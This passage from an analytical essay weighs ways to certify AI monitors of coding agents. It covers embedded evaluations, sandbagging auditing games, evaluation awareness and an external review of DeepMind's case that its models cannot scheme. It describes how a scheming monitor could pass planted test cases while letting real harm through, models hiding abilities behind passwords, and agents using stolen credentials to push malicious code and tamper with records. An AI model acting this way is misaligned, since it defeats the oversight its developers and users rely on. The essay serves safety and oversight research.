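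METR found that monitors can catch much more when they can read the agent's reasoning. With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught an average of 52% of completed side tasks without its reasoning and 80% with it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors saw summaries of its reasoning, or because they already caught so many side tasks without it. A weak monitor that can't work out from the code why a deleted check matters may still understand the agent's explanation.

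That help may not last, because it depends on agents continuing to write down what they are really thinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A weak monitor that passed its test mainly by reading an agent's reasoning would lose much of its value if the next agent wrote down less of its reasoning.

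Better instructions can also help. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a detection task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The models averaged 39 percentage points below a perfect score, and the more capable ones did not do detectably better, although a sample of nine would reveal only a large difference. For the seven models tested on both versions of the task, adding instructions on what to compare raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. A weak monitor may therefore fail because nobody has told it what to look for. Good instructions can fix that for known kinds of harm, such as deleted access checks, but they help less with harm nobody has foreseen.

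The capability gap is therefore only a rough guide to whether a monitor can do its job. In these experiments, access to reasoning and better instructions each improved the same monitor's results by about 25 percentage points. A certifier who set a maximum gap would reject some weak monitors that work well and approve some closely matched ones that don't. The second view is stronger on competence, so the certifier should test each monitor on the agent it will watch, with the instructions and access it will have in use.

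### METR's AI analysts

Choosing a stronger model does not remove the problem, as METR found when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 session records, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not read all this themselves, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages.

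The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysts' reports were long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of records. An automated search for records that agents had tampered with found 96 instances but missed several others. METR expects there were more errors it never caught.

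Some of the errors were failures of judgement. In one session, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the write-up and suggested that it might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading. This would be a serious fault in a monitor. The coding agent in the login example also described its change as harmless, and a monitor that adopts the agent's perspective will tend to believe that description.

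METR saw no specific case of an analyst lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so some analysts may have been reading the work of copies of themselves, and a model may judge its copies' work too leniently. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

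Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors in response to METR's doubts. They gave several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, a set of session records that people had already labelled. With false alarms held to 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and about 80% of sandbagging. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

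A monitor usually has the second job. If a company knows that its auditor catches 80% of cases, and the auditor finds 80 real ones, the company can estimate that there were about 100. That is good enough for a survey, but the other 20 or so are still somewhere in the company's systems. An auditor that misses one case in five would also have practically no chance of catching all 300 test cases of the same kind. So a certifier who insisted on evidence of a miss rate below 1% might find that even the best available models fail for some kinds of harm.

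### The reply from the first view

Someone who holds the first view can accept the arithmetic and still object that a monitor able to scheme could pass the test and fail later. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a system that can deceive and recognise evaluations could appear benign during testing and behave differently once deployed. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators check two separate claims: that the monitors would detect a rogue agent, and that they are trusted. A good score on planted cases is evidence for the first claim but may be very weak evidence for the second.

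More testing would not necessarily help. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a candidate is a schemer that would pass any test, and that half of all honest candidates would pass. Out of 1,000 such candidates, 50 schemers and 475 honest monitors would pass, so a candidate that passed would have a nearly 10% chance of being a schemer. The chance rises because the test removes many incompetent monitors without removing any schemers. Raising the number of cases from 300 to 3,000 would increase it further, because fewer honest monitors would pass and all the schemers still would.

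The numbers are invented, and a real schemer might make mistakes. But a model that cannot tell a test from real use, or cannot act on the difference, cannot deliberately pass the test and then fail in use. Its misses have the same causes in both settings, so if the test cases are realistic, the 1% bound should also hold in use. For a frontier monitor that may be able to tell the difference, the certifier needs some other reason to believe the bound will hold.

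## The third view: certify the developer and its whole oversight system

People who hold the third view, including safety engineers and some professional AI evaluators, doubt that any finding about the monitor alone could supply that reason. They want an auditor to also examine how the company trained the monitor, which agents it watches, what happens after the monitor flags something, and who can stop an agent.

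Their doubt comes partly from the limits of testing. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) wrote that they knew of no test that can guarantee a model tends to behave as intended. Some tests can show that a model misbehaves, so they compared testing to a background check, which looks only for reasons to distrust someone. In an early account of its work, AISI also judged the science too young for outside evaluations to act as certification.

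The other reason is that a monitor does only part of the work. Suppose the company with the login software monitors 95% of its agents' sessions, and the monitor flags 99% of the harmful sessions it reads. Automated filters let 80% of those flags through to a person, who recognises the harm and reverses it in time in 80% of cases. The share of harmful changes that the company catches and reverses is then:

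0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 60%

A perfect monitor would raise this to only 61%, while getting 95% of the correct flags to a person would raise it to 71%. These figures are invented, but human review is a real bottleneck, since Anthropic's staff read only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. A certificate for the monitor would cover only the 99% in this calculation.

### Product, process and organisation

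Industries with long experience of accidents don't rely on product tests alone. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design, the factory's production system and the airline that flies it. Medical device regulators inspect the manufacturer's quality system as well as the device. Product assurance is evidence about the product itself, process assurance is evidence about how people build, run and change it, and organisational assurance is evidence that the institution would notice and fix a problem.

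The US Navy's nuclear submarines show what each adds. According to *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026), a post by a lawyer who used to sue the makers of dangerous products, the submarine programme has never had a reactor accident. On the product side, the programme's founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, told Congress in 1979 that engineers designed the equipment for the worst credible circumstances, not average ones. But a reactor that shuts down safely on command is little help if the operator doesn't know when to give the command, so operators train for a year before they board a submarine. Training can get worse without the instructors noticing or admitting it. Senior staff therefore audit the instructors, and the programme's director personally reviews the results.

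Rickover was describing his own programme, and we can't tell from a clean record which of these practices produced it. The lawyer's other experience is better evidence that an auditor has to look past the paperwork. In about 100 interviews under oath with managers, safety experts and others responsible for preventing injuries, the people in charge did not seem to know that a safety policy existed at least half the time, and could not summarise it at least 90% of the time. These companies were being sued, so they may have been worse than most, but an auditor who read only their policies would have got the wrong impression.

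The same applies to AI companies. An auditor could check OpenAI's log of its most severe alerts to see how often staff followed the company's 30-minute rule for pausing an activity.

Proposals for auditing AI companies divide the work in a similar way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates model, system and company governance risks. It places monitoring, access controls, logging and incident response at the system level, and release decisions and board oversight at the governance level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits assess risk across the whole organisation, and proposes four assurance levels to make clear what an audit can and cannot establish. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so it does not expect the most demanding audits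 soon.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Outside testers have usually seen little of a company's processes. Until recently they often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits.

Apollo Research wants independent evaluators to work inside the developer, with much the same access as employees. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

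Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report their findings publicly. This forces the developer to replace vague claims, such as that oversight is "robust", with claims specific enough to refute. For example, finding a single unmonitored agent would refute the claim that monitors run everywhere.

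In November 2026 monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this method to monitoring and proposed six claims for evaluators to check. The first, coverage, is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses agents internally. The second, capability, is that monitors would detect a rogue deployment, meaning an agent working inside the company but outside its control. The third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Together, the six claims are meant to establish whether anyone would notice an agent that subverted its monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. The proposal does not cover containment, such as isolated test environments and tools that block an agent's actions.

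Coverage is the easiest of these to test, provided the evaluators count every place where agents run. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but a figure for coding traffic may leave out tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators would need their own list of places where agents run, perhaps built from computing bills and access records, to compare with the monitors' logs. To test capability, they could use planted cases, as in the second view, but run them through the company's live system.

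### Testing whether a monitor deserves trust

Trust is harder to test, but one way is to treat the monitor as another model that might scheme. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about a frontier model: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it in internal use, and people would detect reasoning about it. Evaluators could use each claim to decide what to look for in a monitor.

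Evaluators could begin with how the developer trained the monitor, which they couldn't learn from the finished model alone. Apollo Research has proposed outside assessments of whole training runs, covering intermediate versions of the model, the training tasks, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. For the login monitor, evaluators would check whether training ever rewarded raising few alarms. If it did, and successive versions gave lower and lower scores to the same harmful sessions, that would seriously weaken the claim that the monitor can be trusted.

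They could also test whether the monitor stays silent when it has a reason to, for example by telling it that the company will retire it if it raises another alarm. Unlike the test that suits the first view, this would show whether the monitor lets harm through without being asked to.

Checking the monitor's record in real use is hard because the harmful sessions it misses may be rare. If one unflagged session in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. Evaluators would do better to start with harm discovered another way, such as through a customer complaint or a failed security review, then trace it to the session and check the score the monitor gave.

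The monitor's own reasoning could provide the most direct evidence. If it wrote that the missing login check was dangerous and then scored the session as harmless, the evaluators would have good grounds to reject the trust claim once they had ruled out an ordinary error. Finding no such cases would be weaker evidence, because a monitor may not write down everything that affects its score. All these checks are better at exposing a dishonest monitor than at proving that a monitor is honest. But a dishonest monitor would have to pass several quite different checks, which is harder than passing one test many times.

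### The pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI has agreed to a limited trial, which Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026). Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. The pilot covers four areas, which closely follow Apollo's four claims about frontier models.

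The evaluators will work under "scoped rules of access", so they will not see everything. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how far to trust a favourable finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and OpenAI's agreements with three other assessors, but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

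The pilot is also narrower than a certifier of monitors would need, because its four areas do not include coverage or the speed of human review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors continuously examine agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pilot's four months are barely longer than one of those reporting periods. A good result would be useful evidence about OpenAI's models, but it would not certify the company's oversight.

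### Certifying the login company's oversight

An auditor who took the third view would certify that the company with the login software can catch and reverse harmful changes by its coding agent. The certificate would include the monitor, the share of sessions it reads, the threshold for a flag, the filters between the monitor and the reviewers, the number of reviewers, and the time they need to undo a change.

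The auditor could test all of this together by planting a harmful change in a copy of the software and checking whether anyone reversed it. These drills take up reviewers' time, so the auditor could not run many. If the company caught 18 changes out of 30, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. The auditor would still need separate evidence on each part to narrow that range and to find out which part had failed.

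If the company replaces its monitor with a newer model, a certificate for the old model does not cover the new one. A certificate for the whole system could stay in force if it included a procedure for such changes and the company followed it. For example, the company might run both monitors on the same sessions for a month, repeat the planted cases, and set a new threshold before switching off the old monitor. Pistillo and Stix recommend that American defence and intelligence agencies do something similar. An agency would write down the results it expects, test the model against them, start it on low-stakes work, and send it back for closer testing if it behaved worryingly.

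Replacing the agent also needs a procedure. Help Net Security notes that after a company swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps comparing it with what was normal for the old one until someone updates the rules. The third view has a clear advantage here, because a certificate for the monitor alone would also be unaffected if the company dismissed half its reviewers, even though the company might then miss far more harm.

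But a good procedure for replacing the monitor can't make up for evidence that no longer applies. If the old monitor was too weak to scheme and the new one is a frontier model, the company has lost its main reason to trust the monitor. The certificate should therefore specify which replacements the company can make by itself and which require the auditor to reconsider whether the monitor can be trusted.

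### Cost, access and dependence

Auditing a whole organisation is expensive. The pilot will take six people a combined two years of work to examine one part of one company's risk. A small firm that only uses a coding agent could not afford a similar audit. It could rely on an audit of the developer for how the monitor was trained, and pay only for a check of its own coverage, reviewers and response times.

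An organisation can also change faster than an audit can follow. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* rates companies' safety culture from −2, where the company bans safety work, to 7, where it has positive evidence that its safeguards have no gaps. The author's ratings of OpenAI ranged from −1 to 2.5 during 2026. They are one outsider's opinion, but they illustrate why a single visit may not be enough and how much judgement goes into rating a culture. Auditors could assess coverage and response times more reliably.

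Access is a problem because developers have trade secrets to protect and, for now, decide how much to show. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". Supporters of embedded evaluation reply that evaluators on the developer's premises can see more, under tighter security, than outsiders could. That is plausible, but access only makes it possible to gather evidence, a distinction made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

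A more serious objection is that the evaluators depend on the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces close funding and staffing ties between evaluation organisations and the AI industry, and notes that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Unlike embedded evaluators, a resident inspector at an American nuclear plant works for the regulator and does not need the plant's permission to come back.

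Evaluators have adopted rules to protect their independence. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also ask developers to host several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges the organisations it works for, but refuses payment that depends on the outcome and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

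These rules deal with the most blatant conflicts of interest but do less about an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) imagines a developer that offers an evaluator a much better-paid job during an evaluation, and argues that the Forum's detailed standard would not catch a pending offer. The standard also could not stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. Having several evaluators helps a little, since a developer would find it harder to win over all of them, but they may all want to return. The objection is strong as long as developers choose their evaluators. It would be much weaker if the law appointed the auditors and guaranteed their access.

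A certificate for the whole system could also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. If code goes live with the login check deleted, the monitor's developer can blame the reviewers, the reviewers can blame the filters, and the company can cite its certificate. The best answer is to keep the claims separate and make a named person responsible for each. The auditor should also not let good results on one claim make up for failure on another, because a dishonest monitor would protect nobody even if its coverage were excellent.

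### Room for a finding about the model

The third view therefore still needs evidence about the monitor, and the other two views supply much of it. A miss rate on planted cases supports the capability claim. A finding that the model is too weak to scheme supports the trust claim, and is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the company's good conduct. The auditor would treat either finding as evidence for one claim, and outsiders could challenge it, as they did with DeepMind's inability case.

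A weak monitor may also be worth keeping after a stronger one takes over the main job. Marcus Williams, who appears to work on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote in an online comment that it makes sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, but that several monitors, including older models, read each agent's record. Suppose a frontier monitor deliberately passes 20 harmful sessions, and an older model that is too weak to scheme would flag 30% of sessions like these. If the older model's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. The true chance would be higher, because a scheming monitor could choose to pass only the harm that the older model was unlikely to understand. The company would also need staff to investigate when the two monitors disagreed, and testing the models could not show whether it had them.

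## Can tests show that a model is incapable of scheming?

A model that fails a stealth test may be unable to do the task, or it may have the ability and not have shown it. Under the first view, a certifier has to tell these cases apart, because only a model that lacks the ability is too weak to scheme. A failed test isn't enough to tell which is true, and in the most careful trial so far, experienced testers mostly got it wrong.

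### Why a capable model might fail

The most innocent reason a capable model might fail a test is weak elicitation. The testers may have written poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or allowed too few attempts. The DeepMind team raised this possibility about its own results, saying that some models might have failed through lack of curiosity. Testers can fix this problem with more effort, since the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

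Another reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The remedy is to make tests look more like real use.

A model that sandbags has an ability but holds it back. A scheming model might do this to win its overseers' trust, but sandbagging can also arise without scheming, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill and only teaches the model not to display it. Better instructions and more realistic tests may not be enough to reveal the ability, because the model will still underperform wherever it has learned or decided to.

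### How much a failed test proves

Suppose a certifier has 1,000 candidate models and believes that 100 of them, or 10%, are capable of scheming. The 900 incapable models always fail the test. A capable model that tries its best fails only 5% of the time. If no model ever hides its ability, 5 capable models fail alongside the 900 incapable ones, so the chance that a model that failed is capable is:

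5 / (5 + 900) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose that one capable model in five hides its ability, and that a hiding model fails 95% of the time. Of the 20 that hide, 19 fail. Of the 80 that try, 4 fail. The chance becomes:

(19 + 4) / (19 + 4 + 900) ≈ 2.5%

A certifier might accept 2.5% for some uses. But 19 of the 23 capable models that fail are hiding their capability, and these would make the worst monitors. Such models made up 2.0% of the candidates before the test and make up 2.1% of those that failed it. The test removed most of the capable models that weren't hiding their capability, but almost none of those that were.

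Repeating the test doesn't help much either. If each model takes five independent tests, and models that hide their ability do so in all five, a model that fails every test still has about a 1.7% chance of being capable. If no models hid their ability, the chance would be less than one in 20 million. These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on how often capable models hide their ability, which the test does not measure.

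### The external review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett examined DeepMind's argument that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering. Reviewers who follow it break an argument into claims and search for *defeaters*, doubts that could overturn a claim. They count a case as complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

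The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. This is the same comparison as in the example above, but they made it without numbers because the numbers would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that current models did not reliably find and remove the particular obstacles in the situational-awareness tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that matter to a certifier, that the model lacks the stealth and the situational awareness it would need in real use.

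One reason was that the tests covered less than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness challenges depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Among the stealth challenges, they gave real weight to only two, Cover Your Tracks and one in which the model had to get past an automated filter. They found Strategic Rule Breaking, the challenge most like the problem a dishonest monitor would face, less convincing because a model could fail it through poor planning. A certifier who adapted it for monitors would need to make the planning easy, so that a failure would be evidence about the model's capacity for stealth.

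The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that had not required much stealth. In two such cases, a single bad change passed ordinary controls. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

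CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as their financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur would have to produce such a change on purpose and escape suspicion afterwards. Still, controls that let through an accidental fault would probably let through a deliberate one that looked the same. This counts against DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth.

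The reviewers then built three counter-cases, which are arguments for why the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The first objection is to the use of test results. DeepMind acknowledged that its models might have been sandbagging but gave no argument to rule it out. A model that failed to change a setting may have lacked situational awareness, or may have had it and chosen not to act. The reviewers added that industries where failures can cause severe harm often demand failure rates of around one in a billion, which nobody can establish by testing behaviour alone. By the rule that gave a 1% bound for 300 clean cases, a certifier would need about three billion clean cases. That standard seems too strict for a monitor that is one safeguard among several, but 16 challenges are still very few.

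The second counter-case is that the comparison between AI models and human employees is flawed. An AI model can work much faster than an employee, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Human reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. In one of DeepMind's own challenges, models swayed people towards a wrong decision without being detected 35–56% of the time. The third counter-case is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, which is the third view's main point.

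The reviewers also called DeepMind's evaluations thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and found the argument unusually explicit compared with what most developers publish. They said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They contacted DeepMind only to clarify the main claim at the start and to invite comments on a draft near the end. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a release. Some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. If so, that would answer the complaints about paperwork but not the one about sandbagging, which DeepMind had raised itself.

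### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an experiment on whether testers can detect sandbagging, in which two teams competed at AISI, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored below their ability on some tests unless the input contained a password, which let the red team confirm that the ability was still there. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

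A blue team of about the same size had to say which of the five models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare them with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 hours and could not train the models. It was right about only one of the five, Oak, which it suspected of sandbagging. It also suspected all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging too. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, which was harmless, but dropped its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two of the five correct.

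The mistakes about Cedar and Yew are the most worrying for a certifier. The red team had trained Cedar, a much larger model, to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. After the first phase, the blue team put the chance of sandbagging at 25% for Cedar and 95% for Yew. A certifier who made the same judgements would have rejected the weak model and approved the one trained to look weak.

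Part of this error came from the set-up. The blue team expected more of Yew because of its apparent size, a mistake that a certifier with the developer's records would avoid. The rules also rewarded the blue team for stating extreme probabilities. The team had no time to train Yew in the second phase, and later analysis suggested that training it would have made the team less suspicious.

Across the game and the follow-up work, the researchers studied ten methods:

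| Method | What testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Read the model's work for mistakes that look deliberate | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompting | Vary the instructions and look for jumps in score | Unreliable, since harmless models improved too |
| User personas | Have the model write a user's words, in case it gives itself away | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | Look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity | Pointed to Cedar but not Oak, and reacted to double negatives |
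| Sandbagging probes | Look for internal signs of deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing | Add random noise to the model and see whether its score rises | Some signal, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders | Split internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but of unclear use |
| Training on the same test | Train the model on one correct example from the test | Restored full performance in Cedar and Oak, but also improved some harmless models |
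| Training on other tests | Train on one test and look for gains on another | Exposed Cedar, which underperformed widely, but not Oak, which did so on one test |
| Anti-refusal training | Train the model to stop refusing requests | No improvement |

The researchers tried sandbagging probes, fuzzing and sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The blue team had run out of time, so the researchers also found out only then that training on the right test would have exposed Oak.

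The false positives came partly from weak elicitation. Harmless models often improved when the blue team changed their instructions, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points, although Baobab had not been hiding any ability. When a model improved, the blue team could not tell why its earlier performance had been worse.

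The experiment can't show how often testers would make such mistakes, because it involved only one blue team and both of the final sandbagging models came from the same base model. The red team also trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about when to do it. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that a model that had to reason about this might be easier to catch. UK AISI also checked its past tests of a wide variety of models and found no evidence of sandbagging, but the game is a reason not to put too much weight on such a search.

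### Do weaker models recognise fewer tests?

A model has to recognise a test before it can decide for itself when to underperform. If weak models couldn't recognise tests, the first view would be much better supported.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. Within each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.

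Older and smaller models showed less evaluation awareness, but still a lot. The lowest score was 0.76, shared by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's inability case. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only two of DeepMind's eleven situational-awareness challenges, yet it could tell tests from real use far better than chance.

A dishonest monitor with a score of 0.76 could let real harm through without failing too many tests, because it doesn't need to classify every session correctly. It can flag harm whenever it is unsure and stay silent only when it is confident that a session is real. Suppose its impressions of test and real sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give a score of 0.76. If it sets its threshold to miss only 1% of planted harmful cases, it can let through about 9% of real ones. With a score of 0.89, it can let through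 about 28%. This is a rough calculation, and telling planted sessions from real ones may be easier or harder than telling apart the records in this collection. But it shows that a monitor that is fairly poor at recognizing tests could still miss harm several times as often in real sessions as in tests.

The scores may also be inaccurate. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on unprompted awareness, because a model is unlikely to spot a test on its own if it can't do so when asked. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. A model could sandbag the test by deliberately giving wrong answers to appear unaware.

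Other studies make size look like an even less reliable guide. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found that smaller and earlier models generally lagged on a broad set of awareness tasks. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 fairly small models and found no steady rise in evaluation awareness with size. In the Gemma 2 family, the smallest model classified 77% of the cases correctly and the largest only 51%, which is about chance. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the strongest internal signal separating tests from real use but did no better than chance when asked, so a certifier who only asked it would have missed that signal.

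Small models also vary in how openly they show awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least 93.9% of the outputs from six open models gave no sign that the model suspected a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed its awareness more openly, with "many clear examples" in a set of extreme scenarios, according to Anthropic's findings quoted in Willison (2025), and the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real extreme scenarios.

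Weak models may at least be easier to fool about whether they are being tested. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models recognised tests from the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Testers can copy the format of real sessions fairly easily, but inventing a situation that makes sense however closely a model examines it is much harder.

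### How newer models react to tests

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model acts on it, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a larger role for test awareness in the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, where it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

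*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that included a closely related model. The experiment put Claude models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the line was added, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, but they fit the hope of the first view's supporters that an older model will react less to a test.

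By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did make a difference, and the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. A certifier should therefore worry less about whether a monitor suspects a test than about whether it can work out what the testers want to see. A monitor can easily guess this, because it is instructed to flag harm.

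A certifier also can't assume that a developer behind the frontier will keep producing models that can't recognize tests. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

### Could a weak model hide its ability consistently?

Defenders of the first view reply that sandbagging is itself difficult. The model has to recognise the test, work out which result would make it look harmless, and produce mistakes that look natural every time. A sufficiently weak model would slip up at one of these steps, so if it consistently fails the tests, it probably lacks the ability they measure.

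This is plausible for a model that has to work out for itself when and how to underperform, but wrong for one that learned to underperform in training. Cedar and Oak came from Llama 3.3 70B, which was far from the frontier by the time of the game, and they underperformed consistently without reasoning about it. A developer could produce a similar model by accident. That model would not be scheming when it failed the test, but the certifier would still underestimate what it could do.

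The reply becomes circular when the certifier's only evidence of weakness is the failed test. The certifier trusts the failure because it thinks the model is too weak to fake one, and it thinks the model is too weak because it failed. The reviewers of DeepMind's case made this objection, arguing that even a little strategic awareness would give a model both the ability and a reason to do badly on tests meant to reveal that awareness.

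The example with 1,000 models shows how to avoid circular reasoning. The reply implies that far fewer than one capable model in five will hide its ability. If the right figure is one in a hundred, the chance that a model that failed is capable drops from 2.5% to about 0.7%, which is nearly as low as if no model hid. But the certifier needs a separate reason for the lower figure, because using the failed test to justify it would count the same evidence twice.

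The developer's records of a model's size, training compute and origins provide evidence about its capabilities that doesn't depend on its test scores, and they would have prevented the mistake about Yew. A certifier could also check whether the model is weak at ordinary work that it has no obvious reason to fail on purpose, such as fixing bugs for paying customers. This evidence is only indirect, but it isn't circular, and it is strongest for old, small models with a well-documented history.

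### Training the model on the task

The auditing game suggests a more direct approach, since training on a single correct example brought out all the ability that Cedar and Oak had been hiding on that test. If such training cut a hiding model's failure rate from 95% to 20%, 4 of the 20 hiding models in the earlier example would fail instead of 19, and the chance that a failing model is capable would drop from 2.5% to 0.9%.

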